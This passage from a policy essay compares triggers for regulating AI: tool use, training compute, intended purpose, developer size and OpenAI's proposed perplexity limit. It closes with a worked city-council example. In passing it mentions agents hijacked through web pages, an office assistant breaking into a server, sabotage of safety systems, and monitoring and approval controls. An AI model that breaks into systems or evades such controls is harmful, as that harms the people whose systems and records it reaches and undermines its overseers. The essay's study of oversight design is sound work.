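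A buyer might understandably ask for the ban anyway, because the supplier bears most of the cost at first and the buyer gets whatever protection there is. It's also much easier to write "no agents" than to inspect every supplier's systems. A narrower clause could forbid agents that can read the buyer's data or write to the buyer's staff, and still allow the stock-ordering agent.

A more general argument is that restrictions on tools will be too expensive to last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern discusses "Tool AIs", which would be confined to tasks such as classification and prediction, while people approved and carried out every action. Supporters hope this would give equally intelligent results without the danger. Gwern argues that Tool AIs would be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, because agents can act for themselves and learn how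 to learn. If he is right, anyone who uses only Tool AIs will lose business to competitors who use agents.

The claim about intelligence is more doubtful than the one about economic value. In Pachocki's account, modern AI gets most of its ability from training a very large model to predict a vast amount of data, and later methods such as reinforcement learning bring that ability out. A model trained this way can be highly capable before anyone lets it act. The claim about economic value is harder to rebut. If an assistant can only suggest a repair, an engineer still has to make it, and a competitor's agent may have finished by then.

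This is a strong argument against a ban, but a trigger may instead lead to a log entry, a list of permitted destinations or a delay for one message in fifty. Some controls are less burdensome than people expect. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA needed far fewer approvals than the basic agent and still completed more tasks. Other controls have drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Monitoring uses computing power, and people become less attentive after too many approval prompts. Gwern's argument also implies that the actions any restriction forbids will become more valuable as agents improve, so a company that accepted a restriction in 2026 may find it intolerable two years later, even if the danger is the same.

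The third premise is therefore true of some restrictions and false of others, so anyone defending a trigger must say which restrictions it imposes.

### Computing power, purpose and size of developer

Lawmakers have mostly preferred other triggers, such as training compute, which lets controls begin before anyone has connected a tool. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a compute threshold can quickly go out of date. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As computing became cheaper, that threshold would have captured many models well behind the most advanced ones, so legislators added a second condition, a cost of at least $100 million.

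A compute threshold can also miss what makes a system dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the software around a model and from the computing power used to run it, as well as from training.

A trigger based on purpose, like the one in the EU's AI Act, covers a system that ranks job applicants even if it has no tools. It would miss an office assistant that breaks into a server, because that isn't the assistant's intended purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that use-based rules can burden innovation as much as rules on models, and often more, because users also have to comply and some will avoid the technology altogether.

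They propose regulating the large companies that build the most advanced systems. The trigger could be a certain amount of yearly spending on AI research or computing power, which they expect would cover five to ten American firms. Regulators could then look at everything such a firm does, including how it protects secret training methods and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A trigger based on tool calls would miss both of these because neither is a property of a model.

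A test based on spending rather than revenue has the practical advantage of covering a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything. Such a laboratory might have too little revenue to fall under California's present law. But a spending test would miss companies that spend little on AI research, such as a small firm that gives a bought model access to hospital records. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this gap because they propose their trigger only for the new risks of the most advanced systems and leave room for other rules elsewhere.

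A law could use both developer size and tool use as triggers, because they would serve different purposes. Size could determine which developers must have safety procedures, and tool use could determine which of a developer's, say, 10,000 daily jobs need monitoring.

### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki argued for perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure for industry-wide limits. According to Reuters, he wants developers to commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

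OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity. A program shows the model a text that it did not train on and records the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. For a text of N tokens, the score is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is then e raised to the power L. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. A later model scored about 0.76, or 47%, and began producing what Pachocki called groundbreaking results in mathematics.

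The perplexity score has one clear advantage over training compute: it reflects the gains developers make as they keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Zvi's commentary on the proposal, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who, in a personal capacity, called it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

But the score misses much of the progress made after the first stage of training. Zvi observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came after that stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have let most of that progress through. A developer could avoid a future limit by no longer improving its base model shortly before reaching it and working on reinforcement learning and tools instead.

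It's also unclear where to set the limit. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A supporter can cite this uncertainty as the reason to stop before that point. A critic can answer that nobody can say what harm a limit of 0.7 would prevent, or whether 0.72 would be just as dangerous. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's warning that the score has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Near that floor, a smaller fall in the score would mean a larger gain in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would not represent equal steps in ability.

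Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, PYMNTS reports. This objection matters more for choosing a legal research model than for setting a safety limit, because a model can be wrong about many things and still be good at finding flaws in software.

The same summary cites Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, on the difficulty of comparing laboratories' scores, though he supports the proposal. In the statement that Zvi reproduces, Suleyman published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which Microsoft measured on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. Their scores are comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. For other companies, he suggests measuring bits per byte, which depends on the length of the text and not on how a developer divides it. The companies would still need a common test set.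 Developers could train on a published set to lower their scores, while a secret set would require outsiders to trust whoever ran the test.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rivals will accept a cap, especially Anthropic and the companies that release their models for anyone to download. The condition for exceeding a limit is also unsettled. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't establish how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

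| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A weak model with access to other people's systems | Persuasion in a chat, and dangerous ability before anyone connects a tool | Delay and review for many harmless actions |
| Training compute | Very large models, before anyone uses them | Small models with wide access, and gains from better software | Covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper |
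| Intended purpose | Sensitive uses that need no tools | Harm that has nothing to do with the stated purpose | Compliance work for users as well as developers |
| Size of developer | Risky conduct anywhere in the largest firms | Small firms, and customers who connect tools themselves | Paperwork for a large firm's harmless projects |
| Perplexity | Better base models, however the developer improved them | Progress after the first stage of training, and all access | Sharing commercially sensitive scores |

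Tool use is the only trigger in the table that can respond to an action an agent is about to take. This makes it the natural choice for controlling individual actions, but a poor way to decide which developers a law should cover.

### Four tests for a trigger

A trigger that passes these tests is easier to justify to the people it restricts:

- It states the route to harm that it is meant to block.
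- Someone outside the organisation can check whether its condition holds.
- The controls that follow are in proportion to the harm.
- It states what would end the restriction.

Suppose a city council adopts a rule that puts any AI system with internet access in the top tier of controls. In that tier, a person approves every action, and a specialist reviews the whole system once a year. Of the council's 120 AI systems, 100 have internet access.

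The rule doesn't specify how harm would occur. The council might fear that residents' records will leak, that a stranger will use a web page to take over an agent, or that an agent will attack somebody else's server. Which systems it should worry about depends on which of these it fears. If it fears leaks, for example, it has little reason to worry about the library's chatbot, which looks up opening hours on one public page and has no access to residents' records.

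Internet access is often easy to check, because an inspector can try to open a connection. But the housing department's agent has no internet connection of its own and sends its letters through a mail server that has one. The department can say that the agent has no internet access even though its letters reach people outside. An inspector would need to know whether such relays count as internet access under the rule.

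The rule is badly disproportionate because it applies the same controls to the library chatbot as to an agent that pays contractors. If each yearly review takes three days, 100 systems need 300 working days, which is more than one specialist has in a year. The agent that pays contractors could still be waiting for its review when the next round is due.

Under the rule, a system leaves the top tier when somebody disconnects it, but disconnecting the library chatbot would remove its only function. The rule also makes no allowance for a department that has limited its agent to three trusted sites and tested that limit for a year.

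The council could replace the rule with a longer one: "To stop residents' records from leaking, the council places a system in the top tier if it can read those records and can send information, directly or through another system, to any destination outside the council's published list. Only currently enabled connections and permissions count. A person must approve each message or request to an unlisted destination. The system leaves the tier when an independent tester confirms that it can no longer read the records or can no longer reach an unlisted destination."

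The library chatbot is now free to look up opening hours. The housing department's agent is in the top tier because it sends letters to private addresses that no published list would contain. The department may complain about having to approve the letters, but it can see which harm the rule is meant to prevent and what it would have to change. The council must keep the list current, and an inspector needs both a map of the connections between systems and a network test.

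The new rule still doesn't cover a program that ranks families for council housing and has no outside connections. A mistake by that program could leave a family without a home, so the council also needs a rule based on the program's purpose, whatever it decides about internet access.
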